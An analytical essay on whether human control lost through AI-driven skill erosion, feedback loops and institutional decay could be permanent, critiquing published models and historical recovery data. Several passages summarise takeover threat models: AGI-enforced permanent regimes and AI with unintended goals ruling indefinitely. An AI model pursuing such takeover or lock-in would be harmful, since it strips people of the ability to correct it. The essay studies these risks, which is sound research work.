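$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha (H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta H D$$

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = \gamma (K-H)\,D(1-D) + \delta D^2 (1-D)$$

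Here $H$ is people's skill, from 0 to 1, and $D$ is the share of tasks they hand to AI. In the first equation, people learn at a rate set by $\alpha$ from the tasks they still do themselves, and forget at a rate set by $\beta$ as they delegate. In the second, they delegate more when AI's capability $K$ exceeds their own skill (with strength $\gamma$) and because they copy one another (with strength $\delta$). Park and colleagues keep $K$ fixed, so their model already describes a plateau.

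The factor $H+\varepsilon$ makes relearning slow because people learn in proportion to what they already know, plus a small constant $\varepsilon$ that lets even a complete beginner learn. Park and colleagues mostly set $\alpha$ at 0.05 and $\varepsilon$ at 0.01. With these values, if people stop delegating when their skill is 0.5, their skill rises by about 0.013 in the next unit of time. If they stop when it is zero, it rises by only 0.0005, about 25 times slower.

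To find out when skill collapses, Park and colleagues simulated 100 people with some random variation. When $K$ was below 0.80, average skill stayed above 0.80 in the long run. It fell to 0.59 at $K = 0.85$, 0.16 at $K = 0.90$ and 0.05 at $K = 0.95$. They put the critical threshold at about 0.85, and call the result the enrichment paradox because better AI makes the combination of people and AI less stable.

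They then estimate $K$ for real systems by dividing AI scores on four professional and academic tests by the scores of human experts. This gives 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 two years later. If these estimates are right, AI had already passed the threshold by 2025, and stopping its progress would not prevent a collapse of skills.

But test scores can greatly overstate how well AI does a job. Models much stronger than GPT-4.1 failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for its own staff, and Park and colleagues call their estimates upper bounds. The threshold may also depend on the simulated people's initial skill, which averages about 0.8, just below the threshold. In the equations without random variation, people who start fully skilled and delegate nothing stay that way for any $K$ below 1.

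In the model, making people do some tasks without AI partly remedies the loss of skill. With $K$ at 0.90, requiring this for 20% of tasks raises long-run skill from 0.159 to 0.305. Park and colleagues correctly describe this as preserving 92% more capability, but people would still have less than a third of full skill. Requiring it for 40% of tasks raises long-run skill to 0.53.

Park and colleagues write that current data support the model's decay rates but not its threshold, which follows from the form of the equations and remains a hypothesis. The decay rates are uncertain too, because the medical one, a loss of 2% a week, comes from the Polish colonoscopy study, whereas the Norwegian trial would suggest a rate near zero. Park and colleagues also fit the model to school mathematics scores in 15 countries, using internet adoption as a proxy for delegation, but they accept that this can't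 establish causation.

The paper's most striking claim is that a society that delegates to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without it to recover. Its equations don't support this. The paper puts the time to get from zero skill to half at about 2,000 units, but solving the equation gives about 92, because learning speeds up as skill returns. Elsewhere, it gives a recovery time of about 78 units.

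The length of a time unit also matters, and the paper uses sessions, weeks and months in different places. If a unit is a month and people delegate everything for ten years, the paper's usual forgetting rate of 0.03 reduces skill from 1 to about 0.03, but people who then stop using AI return to 0.5 in about five and a half years. If a unit is a year, ten years of delegation leaves skill at 0.74, far from collapse. A decade of delegation would not take centuries to undo in either case.

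### Relearning from archives, teachers and other countries

The equations also leave out most of the ways people learn. A child who knows no French can become fluent within a few years, because other people already speak it. The model can represent teachers, manuals and training programmes only through $\varepsilon$. Raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.25 cuts the recovery time from about 78 units to 28. Park and colleagues use the low value for institutions and the high one for individuals, but don't measure either.

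Japan in the 1870s shows how much a country with almost no skill in a field can learn from one that has it. Japan had no railway engineers, so the government hired British ones, who built the country's first line, between Tokyo and Yokohama, in 1872. By 1880, Japanese engineers had completed a line between Kyoto and Otsu on their own, including a mountain tunnel.

The American nuclear weapons programme had a harder problem, because nobody outside it could teach its staff the skills it had lost. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. A plant in Tennessee made it until 1989. In 2000, the agency responsible for the warheads decided to refurbish them and needed more Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2009 that the agency had kept few records of how to make the material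 and that almost all the staff with expertise had retired or left.

The agency built a new plant and tried to reconstruct the process from the records it had, but the first results had defects. According to an account from Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the original ingredients had contained an essential impurity, which modern cleaning methods removed. The original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so even perfect notes of their process as they understood it might have left it out. Once chemists worked this out, they were able to produce Fogbank again in 2008. The auditors estimated nearly $70 million in extra costs and a delay of at least a year.

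So the United States recovered a skill after losing most of the people who had it, even though some of the knowledge had never been written down. The recovery took roughly eight years from the decision to refurbish the warheads, which is slow but much closer to the five and a half years in the calculation above than to centuries.

The programme had some advantages that a benefits office might lack. Its chemists could compare the new material with old Fogbank, so they could tell when they had succeeded. An office relearning how to judge claims can study old files, but the decisions in them may have been wrong. The programme also had money and a customer who would not accept a substitute, while a government can always put off retraining caseworkers until the following year.

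Perhaps most importantly, the programme had lost only one specialised skill, and the rest of American chemistry was intact. People who knew how to investigate an unfamiliar material could work out the missing step. Fogbank is therefore weak evidence about a society in which chemists, teachers and auditors have all come to depend on AI at once. Recovery would be harder still if every other country had also become dependent, since there would be no equivalent of the British engineers to hire. Nor can a society go eight years without some services, such as electricity from a grid whose operators have forgotten how to run it by hand.

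### Models that learn from people who learn from models

People who have kept their skills may still fail to use them if they don't notice that anything is wrong. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that language models could make this more likely. Developers train models on what people write and prefer. The models repeat the views they learn to users, and developers train the next models on what those users write.

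When people and AI models learn from each other, the same evidence gets counted twice. Suppose a manager suspects that claimants with foreign bank accounts are usually dishonest. She asks a model trained on the writing of many people who share her suspicion, and takes its matching answer as independent confirmation. She then writes with more confidence, and the next model learns from what she wrote.

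Qiu and colleagues turn this into a simple mathematical model in which $N-1$ people and one language model try to estimate an unknown quantity. Everyone keeps receiving some evidence of their own. The language model trusts people to a degree $\lambda_1$, and people trust it to a degree $\lambda_2$. If

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1 \lambda_2 > 1$$

the group becomes confident in a false answer, however much evidence arrives. Otherwise it reaches the truth. With 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough for the group to go wrong. For much larger groups this sounds almost inevitable, but Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

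Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with views taken from an internet forum. Another copy played an authority that read everyone's views and sent back a summary. On all four topics, opinions converged near one extreme. In one run, on whether the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had betrayed her own ideals by not retiring, the average view moved from about the middle of the scale to 0.9. But their agreement is not very surprising, because the simulated people received no new evidence about the world and were told how much to trust the authority.

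The real-world data are more mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of three switches to a newer version. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures suggested a decline, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

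Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why these drops occurred. Less variety in what people ask a chatbot is also weak evidence that they now believe something false, let alone that they will keep believing it.

This loop could continue after AI capabilities plateau. Companies would still want their models to know about new laws and last week's news, so they would probably keep retraining them on recent writing without making them any more capable. If developers never retrained their models, $\lambda_1$ would be zero, and in the equations people's own evidence would eventually outweigh the models' influence.

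A model can pick up its users' beliefs without being retrained, by searching the web or reading their documents. In the simulation, nobody retrained the authority between rounds, but opinions still converged because the authority read what the others had written. Freezing a model therefore ends the loop only if the model also stops taking in people's current views.

A model that learned nothing new would cause a different problem, because it would still give 2026's answers in 2046. Suppose the right answer to some question was 20 and has since become 10. If people always give equal weight to their own experience and to the model, they settle on 15, an error that persists but doesn't compound. People might also notice the error more easily, since a model that is plainly twenty years out of date arouses more suspicion than one whose answers change along with its users' views.

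### The reversibility threshold at a plateau

In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Sahoo proposes a "reversibility threshold" after which normal institutional processes can no longer rebuild people's lost capacity to govern. Rebuilding would then cost so much for so long that an institution comparing costs would always prefer to keep using AI. Sahoo suggests the threshold depends on how fast AI improves, how much institutions delegate to AI, and how the loss of capacity is spread across their levels.

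Replacing AI with human workers becomes much easier if AI stops improving. Suppose it takes ten years to train a new generation of caseworkers, and AI handles 10% more claims for the same money each year. By the time the trainees finish, the AI system is 2.6 times as productive as the one they set out to replace. At a plateau, its productivity for the same money stays roughly constant, apart from any savings from cheaper computers. The office then faces a large but fairly predictable cost, which a government can plan for.

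An office that has delegated only routine claims to AI can rebuild from the people who still handle the difficult ones. If it has lost skill at every level, including among those who train others, it needs outside help. At a replacement-level plateau, AI might also stay cheaper than people indefinitely, so an institution that considered only costs would never rebuild. But governments pay for many things that aren't the cheapest option, such as a peacetime army, and voters could decide that human judges and caseworkers are worth the money.

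Oddly, AI's rate of improvement doesn't appear in Sahoo's own equation for human capacity $C$:

$$C_{t+1} = C_t\,(1 - \delta D_t - \alpha u_t)$$

Here $D_t$ is the share of decisions that people delegate, and $u_t$ is 1 in years when they leave their capacity unused and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets $\delta$ at 8% a year and $\alpha$ at 9%, so an institution that delegates everything loses 17% of its remaining capacity each year. He estimates it would cross the threshold after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 with standard safeguards such as formal ways to contest decisions.

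These results could apply at a plateau, but the equation can't show that recovery is infeasible, because it has no term for rebuilding. Even if people took back every decision and used all their remaining capacity, $C$ would stay at its reduced level forever. Sahoo therefore assumes the irreversibility he wants to explain. As with Hartzog and Silbey's "half-life", even modest repair would stop the decline short of zero. If an institution kept delegating everything but restored 5% of its missing capacity each year, it would settle at about 23% of full capacity.

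Sahoo's evidence is also weak. One of the works he cites to show that unused skills decay is titled "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory". His main historical case is a fall in US federal spending on prevention and long-term planning, from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. He also says these amounts were about 86% and 52% of all federal spending, which can't be right, since the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007. Even if the decline is real, it shows that politicians moved money elsewhere, not that AI made it too expensive to move back.

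If AI plateaus, the retirement of the last people who can teach the work, as in the hypothetical 2052 case, may matter more than a race with AI. An office that starts rebuilding after they retire has to work from files and trial and error, as the Fogbank chemists did, and may not be able to tell when it has the work right.

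## How long lost control can last

An office that loses its last experienced caseworkers may fail to rebuild this year and again next year, but the loss is permanent only if every later attempt fails too. Whether that happens depends on the recovery rate, the chance per year or decade that a society regains control it has lost. Even a very low rate makes recovery almost certain if it stays constant for long enough.

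### What permanence requires of the recovery rate

Suppose that many societies have lost control and that each has the same chance $r$ of regaining it in any decade. After $n$ decades, the share that has still not recovered is

$$S_n = (1-r)^n$$

If each society has a 5% chance of recovering per decade, about 8% are still unrecovered after 500 years ($0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$). If the chance is 1%, about 61% are ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$). Most people in the societies with the 1% chance would live and die without seeing any sign of recovery, and they might reasonably call the loss permanent. Yet fewer than 1% of those societies would still be unrecovered after 5,000 years.

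The result is different if the recovery rate falls over time. Suppose the chance of recovery starts at 5% per decade and halves every century, perhaps because each generation contains fewer people who know how things could be done differently. Then 60% of societies have still not recovered after one century, 46% after two and 41% after three. About 36% never recover, even though the chance of recovery never reaches zero.

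| Recovery rate per decade | Unrecovered after 100 years | After 500 years | After 5,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 8% | almost none |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 5%, halving every century | 60% | 37% | 36% |

These rates are invented, but the pattern is general. For some societies never to recover, the rates for all future decades must add up to a finite number. In the halving case they add up to $10 \times (0.05 + 0.025 + 0.0125 + \dots) = 1$, and $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ is close to the exact share that never recovers. If the rate never falls below some fixed minimum above zero, the sum is infinite and every society eventually recovers. In Park and colleagues' model of skill loss, slow learning from scratch sets such a minimum, as long as people stop delegating.

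A loss of control can be permanent only if the recovery rate is almost zero or keeps falling quickly. Showing that recovery would be slow, expensive or unlikely in the next fifty years doesn't establish either condition.

### How AGI could stop regimes from changing

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives the most detailed argument that the rate could get close to zero. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. That is roughly replacement level, and the argument doesn't need superintelligence.

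They start with the reasons past governments did not last. Outsiders invaded them, as the Allies did Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, or destabilised them by example. Rulers aged and died, and their successors had other ideas. New technologies favoured new values, as when the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Soldiers, officials or subjects rebelled. If AGI could remove all of these causes, we could infer little about the future from the fact that every past regime changed.

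Suppose a ruler wants to bar people from one region from holding public office forever. At present, he has to write the rule down and trust others to apply it. After his death, officials will make exceptions for people they like, and a later government may decide that the rule was meant only for wartime. With AGI, the ruler could store a mind that understands exactly what he wanted. Copies in many places and digital error correction would protect it from decay and accidents. Three centuries later, when someone with one grandparent from the region applies for a post, the institution could start a fresh copy of that mind and ask whether the rule applies.

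The rule also has to be carried out. AGI systems could do all the institution's work, including policing, so no human official would be able to bend the rule. The systems might drift from their original goals as they learned, but the institution could regularly reset them, have many copies vote, or keep them away from questions that might change their views.

Finally, the institution has to survive its enemies. If it already dominated the world's economy and armed forces, it could build loyal AI systems in far greater numbers than any opponent and watch everyone else closely enough to stop a rival from forming. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

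They claim only that this is feasible, and mostly leave open how likely anyone is to do it. They consider the arguments about storing goals and defeating enemies solid, but are less sure that AI systems can be given the intended goals and keep them. They think that if people kept building more capable systems without solving that problem, AI with the wrong goals could rule permanently.

### What plateaued tools leave in place

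A non-agentic system can be stored for centuries without changing. If the benefits office copied its scoring model onto a thousand disks, the model would give exactly the same scores in 2326. But the model has no effect unless people run it and act on its scores, and most of the old causes of change still affect those people.

Rulers would still age, and a scoring model can't take over when one dies. A successor could use a language model trained on the dead ruler's speeches to predict what that ruler would have wanted, but could also ignore the predictions. But ageing may matter less than it seems. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, unpublished when they wrote, which found that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer, apparently because most lose power for other reasons first.

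If AI plateaus at the level of a tool, officials could still defect. A government might use a program to rank its officials' messages by signs of disloyalty, which would make plotting more dangerous. But people would still have to read the ranking and make the arrests, and whoever read it could leave out a friend's name. A ruler would need thousands of such people, and the security service that watches the others could itself change sides.

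Foreign rivals would also remain, unless something other than AI removed them. Technology would drive slightly less change, since no new generation of AI would upset the existing order, but people would keep inventing other things.

Finnveden and colleagues allow that AI well below human level in some areas might be enough for extreme stability, as might the right combination of technologies without AI. They add that systems with a limited scope might help because their makers could predict their behavior better. That is a reason not to rule out lock-in at a low plateau. But their main argument depends on AI replacing every person the institution relies on, and non-agentic systems don't do that.

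At an agent-level plateau, a regime could hand over routine enforcement to AI and would need fewer loyal people, but still some. A replacement-level plateau would meet the definition of AGI, so the argument would mostly apply. But Finnveden and colleagues don't claim that stable institutions would be possible as soon as AGI exists, because developers might need more time to build systems whose goals stay fixed. If progress stopped before then, a ruler might have machines that could do everyone's job but that he couldn't count on to stay loyal for a century.

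### How often countries have recovered democracy

If the old causes of change remain in place, past recoveries should be some guide to future ones. The best long-run data come from V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg. It scores countries' electoral democracy each year from 0 to 1, based on how free elections, speech and association are. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) studies every episode of autocratization since 1900, defined as a decline of at least 0.10 in this score. It counts a decline as reversed if a rise of at least 0.10 begins within five years of the decline's end.

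Countries reversed 98 (48%) of the 204 declines that had ended by 2022. They reversed 42% of declines before the mid-1990s and 70% of those since. In 93% of the reversals, the country's score ended up within 0.10 of its earlier level or above it. In the version published in 2025, which adds a year of data, countries reversed 52% of all declines and 73% of those in the last 30 years, and 90% of the reversals restored or improved the earlier level. Even when democracy had broken down completely, 54% of breakdowns in the last 30 years ended with democracy restored in this way, according to V-Dem.

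These rates are far higher than the ones in the table, but we can't extend them over longer periods, because the countries that recover easily do so first. A constant recovery rate of 48% per decade would leave only about one in 700 societies without control after a century. Suppose instead that half of all societies that lose control have a 5% chance of recovery per decade and the other half have none. After 500 years, about 93% of those still unrecovered would be from the half that can't recover. A high average rate early on is therefore compatible with some societies never recovering.

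The five-year rule also makes some recoveries look like failures. Argentina's military dictatorship of 1976 to 1983 doesn't count as reversed, because the return to democracy began six years after the decline ended. Nord and colleagues give Pinochet's Chile and Marcos's Philippines as examples of durable autocracies, but Filipinos overthrew Marcos in 1986 and Chile returned to civilian rule in 1990.

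Other political scientists think the V-Dem figures are too optimistic. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) points out that a country can have a "democratic" turnaround without ever being a democracy. Of the 68 cases between 1900 and 2022 in which a country returned to roughly its earlier score, 36 began and ended as non-democracies.

They then looked at countries that went from democracy to autocracy and back, and checked whether the restored level of democracy lasted five years. Before 1994, it did in about 82% of cases. Since then, it has lasted in only two of about twenty, Mali and Malawi, and both had stopped being democracies by the sixth year. Somer and McCoy (2026), in *Alarm or Caution?*, found similarly gloomy results for gradual erosion under elected governments. Of 25 countries with such erosion since 1990, four have regained their original quality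 of democracy, and only Sri Lanka has kept it for more than five years. Three of the four recoveries began in 2021 or later, so it's too early to know whether they will last.

Bianchi and colleagues explain why the damage lasts. Autocratic governments leave behind laws and loyal appointees that take years to remove lawfully. In Poland, judges and a president allied with the defeated Law and Justice party obstructed the next government's reforms. New leaders may also like the powers they inherit. Zambia's president Hakainde Hichilema, whom his predecessor had imprisoned, decriminalised criticism of the president but later introduced intrusive cybercrime laws. A government might be similarly tempted to keep an inherited scoring model that made life difficult for its opponents.

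Regaining control is worth less if a society can lose it again. Suppose that each decade, 5% of societies without control regain it and 20% of societies with control lose it. In the long run, only a fifth of societies will have control at any one time. Each society recovers repeatedly, but humanity still loses most of the value that control would have given it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord define existential catastrophe in terms of lost expected value, so entering such a cycle could qualify even though no single loss of control is permanent.

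For plateaued AI, the bigger problem with these data may be that they might not show this kind of erosion at all. A country with free elections and a free press could keep its V-Dem score even if officials no longer understood their own offices' decisions. The countries that recovered also still had competent judges and officials, so many of their institutions worked once people had removed the ruler. Where those skills have been lost as well, recovery would probably take longer than these figures suggest.

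### Totalitarian states and a world without rivals

Totalitarian states, which try to control almost every part of people's lives, have come closest to deliberate lock-in. They have not lasted especially long. The Khmer Rouge held Cambodia for under four years, and Nazi Germany lasted 12. The Soviet Union lasted 69 but became much less totalitarian after Stalin died in 1953, as China did after Mao died in 1976. The main exception is North Korea, which has existed since 1948 and has passed power from father to son twice without loosening its control much.

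The economist Bryan Caplan thinks this record might be partly due to luck. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), and in a summary on the economics website Econlib (2005), he argues that to last longer, a totalitarian regime must find successors who still believe in it, which is hard if they can see that people abroad are richer and freer. The regime could cut them off from the outside world, but then it would fall dangerously far behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma, because there would be no foreigners to envy and no rivals to fall behind.

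Caplan reported on Econlib (2008) that he saw a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government emerging in the next thousand years and lasting at least another thousand, though he admitted that this involved guesswork. For such a government to have even odds of lasting that long, the chance of recovery from its rule would have to be below 0.7% per decade. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* expresses doubt that a regime would get that far, because it would first have to dominate much of the world, then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change.

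North Korea suggests that Caplan's dilemma is less strict than it looks. Its government accepted being far poorer than South Korea, kept most people from finding out how others live, and relied on Chinese support and eventually nuclear weapons for safety. So a rival next door doesn't guarantee change, at least within 78 years. But plateaued AI has had little to do with this so far, since the government kept control through informers, prison camps and control of the radio.

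The chance of recovery depends heavily on the number of independent countries. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* lists 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Suppose people lost control in all 179 countries, and each country had an independent 1% chance of recovery per decade. The chance that at least one would recover in the first decade is $1 - 0.99^{179} \approx 83\%$. For a single world government with the same rate, it is 1%. A recovered country could shelter exiles, show other countries that the alternative worked, and send them teachers, as Britain sent railway engineers to Japan.

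### If every country erodes at once

That calculation assumed that each country's chances were independent, and they might not be. If most governments bought similar systems from a few suppliers and let the same skills lapse, whatever blocked recovery in one country would probably block it in others. Past recoveries also relied on outside help. The number of countries in a reversal rose from one in 1928 to 13 in 1944, largely because Nazi Germany and its allies had occupied European countries. Dutch officials and judges needed Allied armies to free the Netherlands. If every country had lost control, none could provide that kind of help.

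Outsiders have also kept bad governments in power. Nord and colleagues find relatively few reversals during the Cold War and suggest that foreign support for authoritarian rulers was one reason. If institutions had eroded in every state, a failing government would have nobody to rescue it either. Much of what helps a country recover also comes from inside it. Democracy Digest's *International support can fuel democratic resurgence* describes a study of eight countries, including Zambia and South Korea, that stopped or reversed a democratic decline. Besides international support, the study points to limits on executive power, mass mobilisation, changes of government, and opposition parties that unite with civil society.

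So far, countries have never all declined together. V-Dem found that 44 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2025, more than ever before at one time, Democracy Without Borders reports. But V-Dem also found that 18 countries, including Brazil and Poland, were becoming more democratic that year, and well over half were moving in neither direction. V-Dem sees tentative signs that the wave may have peaked, as somewhat fewer cases have appeared each year since the late 2010s, according to Re: Russia.

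AI could cause a more uniform decline than politics has, because the same product can reach every ministry in the world within a few years. So far, though, it has spread unevenly. A country where few people use AI in 2026 may still have caseworkers who read whole files in 2050, and they could help a neighbouring country whose own experienced caseworkers have retired. A plateau makes countries more alike over time, since late adopters can catch up once the technology has stopped improving. History is therefore a better guide to the early decades of a plateau than to a time when every country has used the same systems for three generations.

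### Bad arrangements that nobody enforces

Someone who believes that erosion alone could be permanent might object to this focus on regimes, because some of the worst arrangements in history outlasted every regime that took part in them, without a global enforcer. Mesopotamian laws regulated slavery about 4,000 years ago, and Mauritania became the last country to abolish it only in 1981. Slavery survived the rise and fall of states, religions and economic systems because slave owners in each place had their own reasons to keep slaves.

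Foot-binding in China is an even better parallel, because the authorities once tried to stop it. For most of a thousand years, families broke and bound their daughters' feet, largely because they feared that a girl with natural feet wouldn't find a good husband. The Qing government banned it in the 1660s but gave up within a few years. No single family could safely stop while the others continued. People could become trapped in the same way by non-agentic systems. For example, job applicants and employers who hate automated hiring lose out if they alone stop using it.

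These cases show that a recovery rate can be far lower than V-Dem's data suggest. An arrangement that ends after 4,000 years represents one recovery in 400 decades, or roughly 0.25% per decade. At that rate, 88% of such arrangements would survive 500 years and 29% would survive 5,000.

But both arrangements ended, and foot-binding ended quickly. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, parents joined societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Families no longer had to stop alone, and in many places the custom disappeared within about a generation. Reformers could also point to other countries where women's feet were not bound. When an arrangement lasts a very long time, this may be better evidence that no one has found a way to coordinate than that people couldn't change it if they did.

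In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that past change is no guarantee of future change, just as a ball on a roulette wheel moves wildly before settling in one slot. He focuses on events that could easily have gone otherwise and whose effects last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's future. He prefers this idea to "lock-in" because that word suggests that nobody could change the situation, whereas rulers may be able to change it but never want to. A recovery rate therefore has to account for what people will do as well as what they can do.

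MacAskill gives examples of persistence that required no advanced technology. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, helped wipe out their religion across Europe by 1350. The American constitution has preserved some of its framers' values for over two centuries. He also suggests that rulers could reach "lock-in escape velocity" by using ten secure years to arrange twenty more, then using those to arrange forty, and so on.

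This last idea is the most worrying if AI plateaus, because it doesn't obviously require AGI at the start. Suppose a regime has a 90% chance of surviving each period, the first period lasts ten years, and each later period is twice as long as the one before. Ten periods would take 10,230 years, and the regime would have about a 35% chance of surviving them all. It would still fall eventually, since the chance of failure in each period never shrinks. The ruler would also have to keep finding improvements that double how long the regime is secure. A tool-level plateau rules out the mechanisms MacAskill describes for this, such as AGI that enforces a constitution, digital minds that never die, and citizens designed to be loyal. He assumes that AGI is reasonably likely within our lifetimes and that it leads to explosive technological growth.

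Two of his mechanisms could operate without AGI. Power might become concentrated in one government, as Caplan fears. Or weapons might make defence so much easier than attack that no state could overthrow another, which is already partly true of states with nuclear weapons. That would protect bad governments from invasion, but not from their own officials and citizens.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that a society with some fixed chance each year of entering a state it can never leave will almost certainly enter one eventually. If each loss of control had a 1 in 50 chance of being inescapable, a society that kept losing control and recovering would have a 64% chance of being trapped by its fiftieth loss. Repeated recovery therefore offers no lasting safety if an inescapable state exists. The argument doesn't show that one exists, and it is hard to see how non-agentic systems would contribute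 to one while people still had to run them.

Whether a very long loss of control should count as permanent depends partly on how long we expect humanity's future to be. Sienicki and Sienicki say that people's influence must remain recoverable "under the adopted temporal criteria", which leaves the time limit open. Finnveden and colleagues treat the lock-in of values as significant if it lasts at least millions of years, even if it later ends. If humanity has a million years ahead of it, 5,000 years without control is 0.5% of that time. About 200 generations would be unable to correct whatever was being done to them, but most of humanity's potential would survive.

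Historical evidence can't show how much longer such a loss might last. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, so even if control had stayed lost since the first records, the chance of recovering it could have been as high as 0.6% per decade, and the loss could have lasted by luck.

A slow recovery can also fail because the society goes extinct first. Suppose a society has a 1% chance per decade of regaining control and a 0.5% chance per decade of going extinct from any cause, such as a pandemic it can no longer manage. It then has about a one in three chance of going extinct before it recovers. If it does, the loss of control was permanent even though the chance of recovery per decade never fell.

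## Collapse through accumulated damage and other hazards

A disaster that wipes out a society before it regains control may be plain bad luck, but weak institutions could also make disasters more likely, or turn one that people would once have handled into a collapse. Erosion could then do permanent damage even if it lasted only until the next serious disaster.

### How small harms could add up

This is roughly Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, in which many small harms from AI weaken a society until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse. She compares the process to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but their combined effect may be irreversible. People might repair some of the damage, but society would become more fragile overall.

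Her argument relies on the connections between systems. A fault in one system spreads to others that depend on it, the effects feed back and grow, and past some threshold the whole network changes abruptly. Power grids have behaved like this. In August 2003, several power lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees and shut off. A software bug had silenced the alarms in the control room, so the operators didn't realise what was happening. Other lines took on the extra load and failed, and within hours about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had no electricity.

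Most of them had power again within about two days because engineers knew how to restart a grid. Kasirzadeh worries about a world in which many such failures reinforce one another while the capacity to correct them shrinks.

### What the 2040 scenario requires of AI

She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. AI is used throughout homes, workplaces and city services, and five kinds of harm have built up: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic destabilisation and loss of rights. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of propaganda have left people too distrustful to cooperate, faulty AI systems disrupt hospitals and communications, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

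The table gives a rough judgment of the least capable AI that each part would need.

| Kind of harm | What happens by 2040 | AI needed |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Fake videos and personalised propaganda make sensible public debate nearly impossible | Tool level, if people run the campaigns |
| Insecurity | Criminals break into household devices | Tool level |
| Insecurity | Networks of hijacked devices attack power grids with some autonomy | Agent level |
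| Insecurity | Labs with little expertise develop deadlier pathogens | Unclear, since a tool could help with design but people must still make the pathogen |
| Surveillance | Democracies watch their citizens much as autocracies do | Tool level |
| Economic destabilisation | Trading programs set off chains of market failures | Tool level |
| Economic destabilisation | Automation removes nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 | Probably agent level or above |
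| Economic destabilisation | AI maintains and optimises itself, so few new jobs appear | Close to replacement level |
| Loss of rights | Governments and companies profile people, who censor themselves | Tool level |

A low plateau would weaken the economic part most. Tool-level AI might let one caseworker do the work of two, which could eliminate many jobs, but people would still have to act on its output and keep it running. If AI made itself more capable, it would not have plateaued. Kasirzadeh also blames the speed of automation, which left workers no time to retrain. If the technology stopped changing, they would at least know what to retrain for.

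The attack on the power grids doesn't strictly need AI agents. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine without using AI. Power returned within hours because engineers went to the substations and switched it back on by hand. A tool-level society could face a larger attack of this kind, and would have more trouble restoring power if its power companies no longer employed anyone who could work without the software.

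### From erosion to collapse

The scenario depends on two claims: that accumulated damage would lead to a collapse, and that nobody could rebuild afterwards. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that evidence for the first doesn't automatically support the second.

A collapse is much bigger than a run of bad decisions. EA Forum's *Civilizational collapse* defines it as a drastic, prolonged fall in population, or in political, economic or social complexity, across essentially the whole world. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez, who has studied whether such a collapse would soon lead to extinction, uses a stricter definition, under which nearly all the world's industrial farming, water, power, transport, telecommunications and effective government must produce little or nothing for over six months. Robodebt lasted more than four years without interrupting any of these.

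A small shock might be enough to bring down a complex society. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that small failures in complex and tightly connected systems can combine into a disaster even when each part seems to work as intended. Chin adds that harm can be indirect, as when automation causes mass unemployment and this leads to political instability. David Manheim suggests that a certain kind of complexity makes societies fragile, perhaps inevitably. An AI plateau wouldn't prevent this, since organisations could keep connecting the same systems to one another.

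These are good reasons to expect accidents, but we can't infer from them how large the accidents will be. In May 2010, automated trading helped cut the value of American shares by roughly a trillion dollars within minutes, but prices had mostly recovered within the hour. Kasirzadeh uses COVID-19 to show how a local crisis can now spread across the world, but power, water and food supplies kept working almost everywhere during the pandemic.

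Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would collapse even if a disaster killed half of humanity, as long as it left infrastructure intact. Her main reason is that the four billion survivors would be adaptive and knowledgeable enough to keep things running in at least some places. Most of the experts she spoke to agreed that it was very unlikely that all critical systems would fail everywhere, although some researchers think modern supply chains are too fragile to survive such a shock.

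Institutional erosion could weaken that reason. If grid operators, water engineers and transport planners had come to rely on systems that failed in the same disaster, the survivors would know much less about how to keep power, water and transport running. But the loss of skill would have to reach engineers in almost every country, and the scandals over benefits and accounting software are not evidence of a loss that widespread.

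### From collapse to no recovery

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a collapse in one region can quickly have global effects. Interconnection is a reason to expect a modern collapse to spread, but it doesn't show that the collapse would be permanent. Survivors of a global collapse would have no help from abroad, which would slow their recovery, but they could still rebuild with what they had.

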